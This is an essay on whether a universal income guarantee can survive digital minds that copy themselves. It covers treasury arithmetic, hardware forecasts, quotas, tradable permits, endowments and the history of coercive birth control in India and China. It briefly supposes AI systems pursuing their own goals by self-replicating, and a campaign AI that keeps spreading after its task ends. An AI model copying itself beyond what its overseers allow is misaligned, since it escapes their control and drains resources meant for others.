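Hardin made a similar point about altruism. He imagined that God created a species whose members put others before themselves, and argued that even God could not make the trait last, because random mutations would keep occurring. Computers can copy files without errors, so digital minds need not change in this way. But minds that learn may come to want different things. Hanson expects values to drift with age, and thinks members of a very large family of copies would try hard to differ from one another. A creator would need to give the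 minds a reluctance to copy themselves that survived years of experience, or keep checking and correcting them.

The mind's own wishes may also be irrelevant. A company that can profit by running another copy has a reason to do so whether or not the mind wants to be copied. Selection would then favour whatever traits led owners to run more copies, such as being useful or likeable, even if minds were designed not to want copying. Such a design would not prevent theft either, and Hanson warns that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies.

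Designing digital minds not to multiply is most likely to work if one organisation, or a few that cooperate, creates all of them and can inspect them. If there were many independent creators, each would have to give up the gains from making minds that multiply and trust the others to do the same. A government could require this, but it would need to know who was creating minds and what those minds were disposed to do. With that information, it could probably also count the copies and limit their number directly.

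## The argument applied to minds that can be copied

A society that promises digital minds the same support as humans could quickly become unable to provide it if nobody limits the number of copies. Bostrom and colleagues call the usual system of child support "obviously unsustainable" for digital beings. They accept that humans may eventually face the same problem, because evolution favours people who use modern prosperity to raise larger families. But digital minds could fall to subsistence abruptly, so they think societies may need a population policy before the fall begins.

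In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had already considered where a new mind's support would come from in a lightly regulated world with secure property rights, where machines do human work cheaply. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17*, he argues that if minds receive resources from a common pool when they are created, those most inclined to reproduce will probably multiply until the resources run out. The argument applies to humans as well as programs, but programs would exhaust the resources much sooner. This doesn't happen if parents pay for their own offspring, which is the exception Hardin allowed.

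Shulman and Bostrom apply the argument to a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the income as humans do, their numbers could soon grow until paying them all would cost more than a government can collect in taxes. They therefore expect a universal safety net to need rules on reproduction in the short run.

### A reactor that makes babies

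Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could pour garden waste into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. They expect societies would then limit how fast people could reproduce. Without a limit, some people would have enormous numbers of children they could not support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt.

The thought experiment tests whether it is unfair discrimination to limit how often digital minds copy themselves while humans remain free to have as many children as they like. If humans would accept a limit on themselves once they had the reactor, the reason for the limit is how fast the parent can reproduce, not what it is made of.

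The argument assumes that at least some people would overuse the reactor, and we can estimate how many it would take. The world treasury in the earlier example collects $20 trillion a year and spends $8 trillion guaranteeing $1,000 each to 8 billion people. That leaves $12 trillion, enough for 12 billion more claimants. A reactor that produces a baby every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year, so a single reactor would need about 114,000 years to use up the surplus. With 100,000 reactors in constant use, one for every 80,000 people, it would take about 14 months.

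A tiny minority could bankrupt the system, but one enthusiast could not. Each reactor adds the same number of claimants every day, because the babies it produces can't operate reactors themselves. A copied mind, however, can start copying itself immediately.

### The checks that disappear

Even with the reactor, somebody would have to bring the children up. Copying removes that check on human numbers and most of the others.

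| Check on numbers | Humans | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make a new member | Nine months | As long as it takes to copy a file |
| Wait before the new member can reproduce | Well over a decade | None |
| Reproductive life | About thirty years for a woman | No fixed limit |
| Care | Many years for each child | None, since a copy of an adult starts as an adult |
| Parental feeling | Usually makes parents consider a child's prospects | May be missing |
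| Inheritance of the wish to reproduce | Weak | Almost exact at first |
| Death | Ends every claim within about a century | No natural lifespan |
| Physical needs | Food, land and housing | Hardware and power |

Bostrom and Shulman point out that a company or state that creates a mind may lack parental feeling for it. They think the law would therefore have to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough.

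Because digital minds do not die naturally, they could also draw a minimum income for as long as the treasury exists, whereas a human can draw it for a lifetime at most. The need for physical resources is the only limit that still applies to both kinds of mind.

### One willing copier

Suppose for the moment that hardware is unlimited. One mind copies itself once a day, and so does every copy. The number of minds doubles daily and passes 12 billion on the 34th day, when the treasury's surplus runs out.

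The treasury would have very little warning. On day 24 there would be about 17 million copies, and supporting them at an annual cost of $1,000 each would take 0.14% of the surplus. The share would reach 9% by day 30, and by day 34 the surplus would be gone. A surplus ten times as large would last only three days longer. Bostrom and colleagues think that government in a period of rapid AI progress may need to be able to change even its constitution quickly, and this example shows why, since few legislatures could notice the problem on day 24 and pass a law by day 34.

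One copier is enough here, whereas the reactor case required thousands of owners. If the copies doubled monthly instead of daily, the surplus would last 34 months, which is still short by the standards of population policy.

### Hardware sets the pace

Copying a mind may take seconds, but the copy needs a computer to run. Shulman and Bostrom include this condition in their description of explosive growth, which they expect to last only until other constraints stop it. No industry could double the world's stock of computers every day.

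Suppose that the available hardware can run 10 million minds at first, that this capacity triples every year, and that copies fill all of it. A single mind doubling daily would fill the first 10 million places on the 24th day. After that, the population could grow only as fast as the hardware. If the treasury's revenue stays flat, the guarantee lasts about six and a half years, by which time capacity has grown 1,200-fold to 12 billion minds. If revenue grows by 30% a year and the cost of supporting humans stays at $8 trillion, the guarantee lasts about nine years, by which time there would be about 200 billion copies.

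The starting figure is realistic if each mind needs as much computation as a human brain. Shiller estimates that the AI chips produced in a year at 2025 rates can perform about 10²² operations a second, and uses the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵. By these estimates, the chips could run roughly 13 million minds if they were used for nothing else.

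The rate of growth is harder to choose. Shiller cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the chipmaker Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. A contributor to *Futures with Digital Minds* expects more than tenfold growth a year when gains in software efficiency are included. That figure partly reflects companies using more computing power to train each AI system, so the world's total capacity has probably grown more slowly. The table shows how long the guarantee would last at each rate.

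| Capacity multiplies each year by | Revenue stays flat | Revenue grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 8.5 years | 13 years |
| 3 | 6.5 years | 9 years |
| 10 | 3 years | 3.6 years |

At all these rates, the guarantee fails within about 15 years. That is much longer than 34 days, but soon enough to matter to people alive when copying begins. The guarantee would also help pay for the hardware, because each new claimant would have $1,000 a year to spend on it.

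If hardware growth slows, however, the treasury might be able to keep the guarantee. In Shiller's most conservative scenario, capacity levels off at about eight times its 2025 figure. The 10 million minds would become 80 million, and the treasury could support them indefinitely for $80 billion a year. In a moderate scenario, capacity grows 2,500-fold by 2050 and then almost stops growing. That would allow 25 billion minds, which a treasury whose revenue grew by only 3% a year could barely afford. Shiller considers such scenarios lower bounds because they leave out unexpected breakthroughs and the possibility that AI will speed up chip development.

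How long the surplus lasts also depends on how much computation a mind requires. One of Shiller's other benchmarks is a small language model from 2023, which needs about 1/700 as much computation as a human brain. If a mind needed only that much, the chips in the example could run about 9 billion minds from the start, and the surplus would run out within a year of further growth like that in the table.

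### Forecasts of digital mind numbers

These examples assume that copies fill every available computer. Shiller's main estimate instead assumes that people create digital minds because they have a use for them. It adds up the likely demand for virtual friends, assistants, teachers, household robots, researchers, employees and characters in games and simulations, allowing for uncertainty about when each product will arrive and how many people will want it.

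| Year | Median estimate | Mean estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

At $1,000 each, the median number of minds in 2050 would cost $1.3 trillion a year, about a ninth of the treasury's surplus. Supporting the mean number would use up the whole surplus, and the high estimate would cost more than seven times as much. The mean is far above the median because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers of digital workers, researchers or inhabitants of simulated worlds.

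Shiller is estimating demand from human customers, each of whom needs only a limited number of virtual friends, so the median doesn't show that a guarantee would be affordable until the middle of the century. Shiller notes that AI systems left free to pursue their own goals might reproduce and become very numerous if no law prevented it, and that the model leaves this out. The model also leaves out how a guaranteed income for each new mind would affect demand. Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds, because human demand would probably be satisfied before the hardware ran out. Computing power does set the limit in the examples above, because a population of free copiers would keep growing.

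Even a modest number of minds could be expensive if the guarantee entitled them to run all the time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, because few people would spend longer with it. Running it continuously would take 28 times as much computing time.

Experts whom Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* expected faster growth once digital minds exist. In the survey, 67 participants considered a scenario in which the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. They estimated how long it would take for digital minds to match, in total, the capacity for welfare (the capacity to benefit or suffer harm) of various numbers of humans. The median answers were two years for a million humans, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion.

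These medians imply tenfold growth a year between the second and fifth years, and fourfold a year after that. If each digital mind had the welfare capacity of one human, there would be 12 billion of them after about seven years. The example in which hardware triples yearly gives a similar result, although the experts reached their figures in various ways.

However, the survey measured capacity for welfare, not the number of minds. One mind could have as much capacity as a million humans but only one claim to support. Most participants doubted that minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity would account for much of the total in the first decade. If they are right, the number of minds would be within a few orders of magnitude of the welfare figures.

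The experts also disagreed widely. Their average estimate of the time needed to reach the welfare capacity of a billion humans was 89 years, even excluding those who thought it would never happen. Caviola and Saad think the sample probably contained too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The scenario may also not occur, since the experts' median estimate of the probability that any digital mind will exist by 2040 was 40%. The survey therefore gives some support to the claim that numbers could grow within years instead of centuries, but only weak evidence that they will.

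### Sharing a fund with minds that live cheaply

A treasury that could not afford a fixed minimum might divide a fixed fund instead. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this would create a different problem if digital minds cost much less to keep than humans. For illustration, they suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that ratio, if a human needs $1,000 a year, a digital mind needs $8.33.

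Suppose the treasury divides its $20 trillion equally. Once there are more than 12 billion copies, each share falls below $1,000 and humans can't live on it. A copy can live on its share until there are 2.4 trillion claimants. Between those two points, copies have money left over to make more copies while humans go hungry.

The treasury could instead spend each dollar where it does the most good, counting a year of life the same whoever lives it. Shulman and Bostrom call this rationing on an equal-benefits basis. Since $1,000 buys a year of life for one human or for 120 digital minds, the treasury funds the digital minds first. If each can use only $8.33, the treasury can support 1.44 trillion copies before it takes anything from humans. Beyond that number, it withdraws support from humans to keep funding every copy.

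But a digital mind might use far more than $8.33. On faster hardware it could experience many years in one calendar year, and Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost to rise roughly in line with speed until the technology approaches its limits. If the treasury's benefits cover these extra years, 2.4 billion minds running at a thousand times human speed would use up the entire fund. Humans could then lose their support even if the number of digital minds never grew.

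*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* proposes a fairer rule. Many countries pay disabled people extra because they need more, and few people think that this discriminates unfairly against everybody else. A government could likewise pay each human $1,000 and each digital mind $8.33. The three rules compare as follows:

| How the treasury divides $20 trillion | Copies it can support before humans fall below subsistence | What happens beyond that number |
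|---|---|---|
| The same amount to everyone | 12 billion | Copies can live on their share but humans can't |
| Each dollar where it buys the most life | 1.44 trillion, or far fewer if they run faster | Humans lose their support first |
| To each according to need | 1.44 trillion | Humans and copies fall short together |

Payment according to need answers the objection that humans could keep a living income only through unfair discrimination. It also lets the fund support 120 times as many copies as equal division does. But if hardware triples every year, the number of copies can grow 120-fold in a little over four years, so the fund still runs short eventually.

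The same critique questions whether digital minds would be so cheap, since Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that they would be. Shiller's figures imply that a leading AI chip in 2025 cost about $20,000, used a kilowatt of power and could do the work of four or five human brains. With electricity at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour and the price of the chip spread over six years, a mind that needed as much computing power as a human brain would cost roughly $1,100 a year, not counting cooling or idle time. That is more than the $1,000 minimum, so copies of this kind could not have lived on the guarantee alone. A mind the size of the small language model would cost less than $2 a year.

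The doubt was therefore reasonable in 2025 for minds like ours, but it may not be for long. Shiller reports that the computing power a dollar buys has been rising by about 30% a year, which would halve the cost of the chip in under three years.

### Copies that pay taxes

The budget condition shows that a copy makes the guarantee safer if it pays more in tax than it receives. Whether a copy does pay more than it receives depends on the type of guarantee. If everyone gets a basic income of $1,000 a year and earnings are taxed at 30%, a copy has to earn more than $3,333 a year to be a net contributor. If the guarantee is a backstop that only covers the gap between a copy's income and what it needs to live on, a copy that earns enough to live on costs the treasury nothing.

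Copies of a skilled worker could easily earn that much while they were scarce. Mass copying would tend to lower their wages, but even if wages held up, the copies could come to need support once newer minds made them obsolete. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure on owners to delete obsolete minds and use the hardware for newer ones. If a guarantee kept the obsolete minds running, every upgrade would add to the number of minds that needed support.

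For example, a copy might earn $5,000 a year for two years and pay a total of $3,000 in tax before a better model took its job. Under the backstop, its taxes would cover three years of support at $1,000 a year. A company that replaced a million such workers every year would leave the state with ten million unemployed minds after a decade, though it never employed more than two million at once. Human workers also retire and draw pensions, but they work for decades first and eventually die.

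Storing an obsolete mind would cost much less than running it, which could reduce the cost of the guarantee. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of some early AI systems so that they can receive benefits later. But a mind that nobody runs is not receiving an income in the ordinary sense, so society would be promising it less.

### Growth that keeps up with copying

A guarantee remains affordable under any amount of copying if revenue grows as fast as the number of copies. Revenue might grow that fast, since Bostrom and colleagues cite Hanson's argument that an economy of emulated human brains could double every year or even every month. If revenue doubled every year while hardware tripled, the treasury in the example could fund the guarantee for nearly 19 years, and if revenue also tripled, it could do so indefinitely.

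In Hanson's scenario, however, much of the growth comes from the emulations' work. Revenue can keep pace with their numbers only if the average mind continues to produce enough, so fast growth in total output would not by itself keep the guarantee funded. Copies that live on the guarantee without working would add to its cost and occupy hardware that could have run taxpayers.

Fast growth also has to end. In the comments on *Superintelligence 17*, one reader suggests that people could stay ahead of scarcity by spreading through the universe, and another replies that the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time. A civilisation expanding at a constant speed would add about 3% a year to its territory after a century, but only 0.3% a year after a thousand years. A population that kept doubling would eventually outgrow any such expansion. Bostrom and colleagues mention an estimate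 that the reachable universe could support about 10⁵⁸ digital lives over its remaining lifetime. A population that started with one mind would exceed that number after 193 doublings.

Revenue would not necessarily fall behind early on. If most copies worked and were productive, the guarantee might become more affordable for decades as the population grew. It is most likely to fail early if many copies do no work, or if their work soon loses its value.

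### Who would want the copies?

Most humans want only a few children, and digital minds might want no copies at all. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists an internal drive to replicate as only one of many things that could speed up growth.

Yet a guarantee could create a motive to make copies. Child benefits have little effect on human births partly because they cover only part of what a child costs. A $1,000 income for a mind that needs $8.33 would cover its costs 120 times over. A new copy starts out with the same aims as the original, so it might well agree to pool the remaining $990 or so. A mind with no other interest in having copies could then make them for the money. Bostrom and colleagues identify a similar motive in politics, where a mind with a vote could gain influence by making copies that would probably vote the same way. Paying each mind only what it needs would remove most of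 the financial motive but leave the political one.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that it is misleading to think about AI systems' rights as if the systems had human drives. Evolution made humans want to survive and reproduce, but an AI system's makers largely determine what it wants. It gives the hypothetical example of a political campaign that trains AI systems to argue for its candidate on social media. The systems keep arguing after the election, and stopping them might distress them as much as being unable to breathe distresses a human.

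The example suggests that a limit on copying could seriously harm a mind whose training had rewarded it for spreading, and that freedom to reproduce might be worth nothing to a mind trained for other work. Most makers would probably have little reason to create a mind that wants to spread, but a few exceptions would be enough.

The minds themselves may not decide how many copies are made. The experts in the 2025 survey expected companies to create most digital minds in the first decade. A company normally stops adding copies when one more would cost more than it earns, but a guarantee can cover that loss. In the earlier example, a copy cost $1,000 a year to run and could earn only $600. If the state pays the $400 difference, the owner loses nothing by keeping the copy. If the state pays a full $1,000 basic income towards the running costs, the owner makes $600 a year. This resembles the English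 allowances that Mill criticised, except that a company could respond by creating workers immediately.

Companies also have reasons to avoid creating claimants. Shiller suggests that they would not want their products to look too much like slaves, and that specialised tools without goals or personalities may be able to do much of the work. Writing code and answering questions, for instance, don't seem to require a digital mind. If each digital mind brought legal duties, companies would have another reason to use tools instead. The number of claimants could then stay low without any limit on reproduction, as long as tools remained good enough and no one else did much copying.

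### Whether every copy has a claim

None of this threatens the guarantee if digital minds have no moral status and so no claim to support. Even if they do have moral status, voters may not agree to support them. The surveyed experts expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within a decade of the first one, but only limited support for giving them full civil rights.

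In practice, a guarantee may be most likely to survive copying if the society leaves some of its members out. That would not show that guaranteed support and free reproduction are compatible, because not everyone would be guaranteed support. Another reader of *Superintelligence 17* predicts that people will avoid the problem by refusing to treat virtual minds as persons, partly because doing so would be inconvenient. The cost of supporting copies is a reason to limit their number or their claims, but it is not evidence that they have no interests.

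Copies might also have interests without counting as separate persons. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once, other things being equal. On this view, even an identical copy adds experience that can be good or bad. That makes it harder to justify ignoring the copy, but it doesn't settle whether the copy should have its own income or share the original's.

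Making copies share one claim would remove the financial reward for copying. But because copies diverge, a society might grant them separate claims after, say, a year of independent life. Each copy still running at that point would then have a full claim, so the rule would only delay the expense by a year.

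## Limiting reproduction to keep the guarantee

If every copy ends up with a full claim, a society that wants to support everyone has to control how many claimants are created. Mill thought a state could promise well-paid work to everyone born, provided that nobody was born without its consent. The state could give that consent by setting a quota, by issuing tradable permits, or by letting people create a new member if they first set aside enough money to support it.

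### Quotas

A quota fixes how many new members people may create. It is easy to understand and, on paper, treats rich and poor alike. China used two kinds at once. According to *Illegal births and legal abortions* (Hemminki, Wu and colleagues, 2005), a pregnancy was legal only if the couple met the rules on who could have another child and, in some places, only if it also fitted within a local quota. In those places, a couple could meet every rule about their own family and still not be allowed a child.

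Quotas don't account for how much people differ in their wish for children. A couple who would give up a great deal for a third child get the same allowance as a couple who want no children, and the second couple's allowance goes unused.

A quota for each parent also works only if people die. Two children per couple keep a human population steady because the children eventually replace their parents, but digital minds need not die. If every mind, including each copy, may make only one copy, daily copying can still turn one mind into 366 in a year. If each may make two, the newest generation could double every day, and the quota would hardly slow growth. A quota for digital minds would have to limit the total number of minds or the number created each year.

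### Boulding's market in births

In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed letting people trade the right to have children. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) reproduces his plan. Each girl approaching adulthood would receive a certificate for 2.2 children, or whatever number kept the population steady. Boulding called the unit a "deci-child", and ten units would entitle a woman to one legal birth. A woman who wanted three children would need to buy eight units, and a woman who wanted one could sell twelve.

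Boulding thought tradable permits to have children would limit population with the least social control. If few people wanted large families, the price of a permit would fall to zero. He also expected the scheme to reduce inequality, because the rich would spend their money on permits and children while the poor sold permits and had fewer children to support.

This second prediction depends on the price of permits. De la Croix and Gosseries model a country in which low-paid parents want more children than highly paid ones, as is common. If permits are cheap, the poor keep having more children and have to buy permits from the rich, so money moves from poor to rich. The poor have fewer children and gain by selling permits only if permits are expensive.

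Later writers tried to fix other problems. David Heer suggested that the government buy back enough permits to offset any unlicensed births. He also wanted to give parents whose child died before 18 enough permits to have another. Herman Daly proposed that people receive permits at birth and be able to leave them to others in their wills.

If permits for digital minds could be traded, they would go to whoever could make the most money from a copy, which would often be a company. If human couples had to buy permits in the same market to have a child, companies could easily outbid them. A society could avoid this by keeping human births out of the market. It could also auction the permits for digital minds and use the proceeds to support those minds, which comes close to charging each creator for what a new mind will cost.

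### Paying in advance

An endowment requirement makes that charge explicit. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a rule that a creator must set aside enough wealth to guarantee a new mind an adequate life without further help. A fund that pays m dollars a year for ever, and earns a return of r, must contain

m / r.

At a 4% return, paying $1,000 a year requires an endowment of $1,000 / 0.04, or $25,000. The fund earns $1,000 each year and pays it out, so the $25,000 is never used up. A digital mind that needed only $8.33 a year would require an endowment of about $208.

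Covering a mind that never dies costs only slightly more than covering a human. Paying a human $1,000 a year for 80 years would take about $23,900 in advance at the same return, which is only $1,100 less than paying the mind forever. The difference is small because very little money has to be set aside today for payments in the distant future.

The requirement makes creators pay for the minds they create, which recreates the situation in which Hardin saw no public interest in family size. It also slows down people who copy for the sake of copying. In the earlier example, minds that saved $100 a year from their support and needed $1,000 of hardware for each copy doubled in number every ten years. With the endowment, each copy costs $26,000. Even if their savings earn 4% a year, the minds need about 62 years to afford one, so their numbers grow by about 1.1% a year instead of 7%.

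The main danger is that the fund earns less than expected. If returns fall to 2%, an endowment of $25,000 pays $500 a year, and the treasury has to cover the other $500 for every endowed mind at once. The 4% must also be a return after inflation. If the guaranteed minimum rises by 2% a year as society gets richer, the endowment has to be $1,000 / (0.04 − 0.02), or $50,000.

Creators might also borrow the money. Hanson expects lenders to pay for copies and recover the money from the copies' wages. If a copy started with a $25,000 fund and a $25,000 debt, it would be no better off than a copy without an endowment. To prevent this, the law would have to require that the fund be held in trust and forbid creators to pass the debt on to the copy.

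Endowments also favour the rich. Someone with a billion dollars could create 40,000 minds, while many human couples could never afford a child if the rule applied to them. Those minds would cost the treasury nothing, but they could still vote the way their creator wanted. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their duplicates.

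The three instruments compare as follows:

| | Quota | Tradable permits | Endowment requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state sets | Number per parent or in total | Total number | Cost of each new member |
| Who can create more than others | People whom the rules exempt | People who buy permits | People with enough money |
| Who supports the new member | Treasury, if the creator can't | Treasury, if the creator can't | The creator's fund |
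| What could bankrupt the guarantee | A limit set too high, or evasion | A limit set too high, or evasion | Low returns, or evasion |

### Room for minds without an endowment

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that while the world economy is growing, society could allow some "free" progeny, created without an endowment, as long as the population grows no faster than the economy. In the budget condition, this keeps n at or below g, so the treasury's cushion never shrinks.

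Suppose 8 billion people are claimants and the economy grows by 3.1% a year. The number of claimants can rise by 248 million in the first year. If the human population grows by 0.8%, it will account for 64 million of these, leaving 184 million for digital minds. If the limit were meant only to protect the treasury, minds with endowments would not need to count towards it, but Bostrom and colleagues apply it to the whole population.

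They do not say who should get the free places. Giving them to people who could not afford an endowment, perhaps by lottery, would make the system less unfair to the poor.

The number of places would have to depend on long-run economic growth, because minds created in a good year will still need support if a bad year follows. If growth fell permanently to 0.8%, human births would use every place, and if it fell to zero, new members could only replace those who died.

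### What happened when governments used force

The two most ambitious attempts to limit human births both relied on force. That history is relevant to an endowment rule for software, even though such a rule may seem far removed from forced sterilisation.

India began paying people to be sterilised in 1959. According to *Contraceptive sterilisation*, its policy became steadily more forceful until the Emergency of June 1975 to March 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties. In 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, announced that waiting for education and economic development to lower the birth rate was "not a practical solution", and that state legislatures could make sterilisation compulsory. *Sterilization regret in India* reports about 8 million sterilisations during the Emergency, most of them forced and performed on men. *Getting family planning and population back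 on track* attributes Gandhi's defeat in the next election partly to this policy.

Male sterilisation then almost disappeared from the family planning programme, which relied on sterilising women instead. Of more than 4 million sterilisations in 2014–15, only about 100,000 were on men. In November 2014, a surgical team in the state of Chhattisgarh sterilised 83 women in an hour and a half in a disused hospital, and 54 more at nearby sites two days later. At least 13 of the women died, according to *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care*. The Emergency had turned the country away from vasectomy, the simpler and safer operation, though it did not directly cause those deaths.

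China's limits lasted much longer. *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) describes a policy from 1973 that required later marriage and longer gaps between births, and allowed two children in cities and three in the countryside. The one-child policy followed in 1979. From 1980 to 1983, officials ran campaigns to fit women with contraceptive devices after a first birth, sterilise couples after a second and abort third pregnancies. The government began allowing more exceptions in 1984, replaced the policy with a two-child limit in 2015 and announced a three-child limit in 2021.

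Demographers disagree about how much difference the limits made. Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, estimates that China would have well over half a billion more people if it had set no limits since 1970. Gietel-Basten and colleagues compared China with a weighted average of countries that had resembled it before each policy began. They found that the rules of the 1970s reduced births substantially, but the one-child policy made no statistically significant difference.

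Each estimate has a weak point. South Korea makes up three quarters of the average used to judge the one-child policy, and Goodkind points out that its economy was growing exceptionally fast and its birth rate was collapsing. Goodkind credits much of the later reduction to the one-child policy by assuming that fertility would otherwise have risen from 2.8 children per woman to 4, a rebound very few countries have ever experienced. Both sides accept that the steepest fall, from 5.8 to 2.8, came in the 1970s, before the one-child policy.

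The policy did great harm whichever estimate is right. Goodkind reports that nearly one in four Chinese women was sterilised in the early 1980s. Parents who exceeded the quota could lose 10% to 20% of their wages for 3 to 14 years, and local authorities could exclude the extra child from public school. Excluding the child conflicts with the aim of protecting a guarantee, because it takes support away from someone who broke no rule.

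The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Population policy*, argues that giving young women more power over their lives, through literacy and paid work, reduces births more securely than coercion and often faster. His best-known example is the Indian state of Kerala, where most women could read. Fertility there fell from about 3.0 children per woman in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991 without compulsion, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0 under the one-child policy. Across India, women's education explains differences in fertility better than urbanisation, falling poverty or men's literacy.

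Kerala differed from China in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that China would have done as well without force. But it does refute the Indian minister's claim that waiting for education could not work. This is a strong reason to try education and contraception first for humans, who reproduce slowly enough for these measures to take effect.

Sen's alternative would help much less with digital minds. It succeeded because most women wanted smaller families once they could choose, which lowered the average birth rate. A low average rate of copying would not protect the guarantee if a few minds still wanted to multiply.

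### Who agrees and who is coerced

Hardin called for "mutual coercion" agreed on by most of the people affected. India's government used force without that agreement. It had suspended elections at the time, and voters removed it when they got the chance.

Hardin's critics doubt that he wanted coercion to be mutual either. In his 1968 essay, he named races, religions and classes among the groups he feared might outbreed others. He also suggested that, ideally, people biologically fitter to hold property and power would inherit more of it. In "Lifeboat Ethics" he compared rich countries to lifeboats with little room to spare, and argued against both admitting poor migrants and sending food. In a 1997 interview he called a multi-ethnic society a disaster and gave this as a reason to restrict immigration. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organisation, lists him as a white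 nationalist.

These views do not refute the cost-sharing argument. Lloyd and Mill made it long before Hardin, and Mill combined it with a demand for equal rights for women. If parents pay $20 of a child's $100 cost, they have the same incentive whatever their race and whoever does the calculation. Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about digital minds without using any of Hardin's claims about human groups.

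The criticism weakens Hardin's case for trusting a majority with coercive powers. He accepted that the arrangements might be unjust, but he gave little thought to who would suffer. *Down But Not Out* describes forced sterilisation in the United States, mainly of women, which officially ended only in 1981. In Canada, the victims were disproportionately Indigenous women, and in China there are recent allegations of forced sterilisation of women from ethnic minorities. China's written rules had been more lenient towards minorities in some provinces, so fair rules may offer little protection in practice.

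A majority that can make rules for a minority may impose limits that it would never accept for itself. This is a reason to rule out surgery and to prefer rules that apply to everyone and leave officials little discretion, such as a published charge. The danger would be especially great for digital minds, because they might have no vote when humans first decided how many of them to allow.

### What grounds the right to reproduce

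The philosopher Carol Kates argues that reproductive liberty is not a fundamental human right, or at least that it can sometimes be overridden, and that a global agreement should regulate it strictly. Bostrom and colleagues make a narrower claim, that a right to unlimited reproduction is hard to defend where a population could quickly grow until its members live at subsistence level, as with digital minds. How much of the human right would apply to copying depends on what that right protects.

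The right to reproduce exists partly to protect people's bodies. Forced sterilisation and forced abortion are serious wrongs even if the state has a good reason to want fewer births. A state that refuses to let a digital mind use hardware for a copy does nothing comparable, because it leaves the original mind unchanged. But editing the mind to remove its wish to copy itself would be an intrusion much like forced sterilisation. Bodily integrity therefore gives a digital mind no right to make copies, though it does restrict how a state may prevent copying.

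The right also protects family life. Raising a child is among the most important things many people do, and a couple forbidden to have children loses far more than a couple limited to three. This supports a right to have some children, but gives little support to a right to have thousands, since nobody could be much of a parent to them all. A copy of an adult is also less like a child than like a twin with the same memories. Some digital minds might want to raise new minds from infancy, and their interest in doing so would be much the same as that of human parents.

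Equality is another reason, because officials who can decide who may reproduce can also decide which groups should have descendants. Much the same concern applies to digital minds. It counts against banning all of them from reproducing while humans remain free to do so, unless some relevant difference justifies the ban, and against requiring an endowment so large that only the rich can pay it.

These reasons don't give a company a right to make copies, because a company has no body to protect, no family life, and no descendants who might die out. If companies create most digital minds, as the experts surveyed in 2025 expected, most limits on copying would regulate business rather than restrict anyone's reproductive liberty. Bostrom and Shulman compare limits that apply to digital minds themselves to campaign finance laws, which restrict billionaires' political spending even though everyone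 has freedom of speech.

### Would humans accept the same limit?

Shulman and Bostrom think that the speed at which digital minds can reproduce could justify special rules for them. Their test is whether we would accept the same restriction on humans who could multiply just as fast, for instance with the baby-making reactor. If we would, the restriction may also be acceptable for digital minds. This test fits their principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Beings with equal status can sometimes be subject to different rules, but the reason must be something other than what they are made of.

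Human societies have accepted forced sterilisation and much else that was wrong, so predicting how they would vote proves little. The test is useful only if "accept" means "could reasonably agree to", and judging that requires some independent view of what is reasonable.

People who voted to limit reactors would also be limiting themselves, in return for keeping a welfare system that supported them. A digital mind might have no vote and no claim to support. A closer human comparison would be a law passed by people without reactors that restricted only people with reactors and denied welfare to their children. Most of us would find that much harder to accept. The test therefore supports limits on digital minds only if the guarantee that the limits protect also covers them, and preferably if they also have a say in the decision.

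A limit on the reactor would also stop its owners only from having thousands of babies, since they could still have children in the ordinary way. For a digital mind, copying might be the only way to have descendants, so a complete ban on copying would be more like sterilisation. By Shulman and Bostrom's own test, a digital mind should be able to create roughly as many offspring over its life as humans typically have, unless there is some further reason not to allow it.

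The same reasoning makes it hard to justify applying an endowment rule only to digital minds. A mind that made two copies in thirty years would strain the treasury no more than a human couple with two children, provided that its copies reproduced as slowly and cost no more to support. If the couple can have their children without paying $25,000 for each, the mind has a good case for the same exemption. The fairest rule would allow every being a small number of offspring free and charge for any more. Few humans would have to pay, and the rule would not depend on what anyone was made of. But because digital minds do not die, even a small free allowance would have to be spread over a long time.

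Some minds may be too unlike humans for the comparison to give an answer. A limit that humans would hardly notice could be cruel to a mind trained to spread. Shulman and Bostrom warn that digital minds can differ from humans in ways that affect how we should treat them. The best solution would then be to forbid companies to create such minds.

### Finding hidden copies

To enforce any limit, the state must know who is creating minds. China enforced its birth limits in the 1970s partly through collective farms, where officials could easily see who was pregnant. As Goodkind explains, enforcement became harder when the government broke up the farms, and parents and local officials hid births to avoid penalties.

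Because a copy would be easier to hide than a child, Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any computer that could house a digital mind, including privately owned ones. For humans, this would be like letting the police search every home computer, and it would be worse for digital minds because the computer holds their thoughts.

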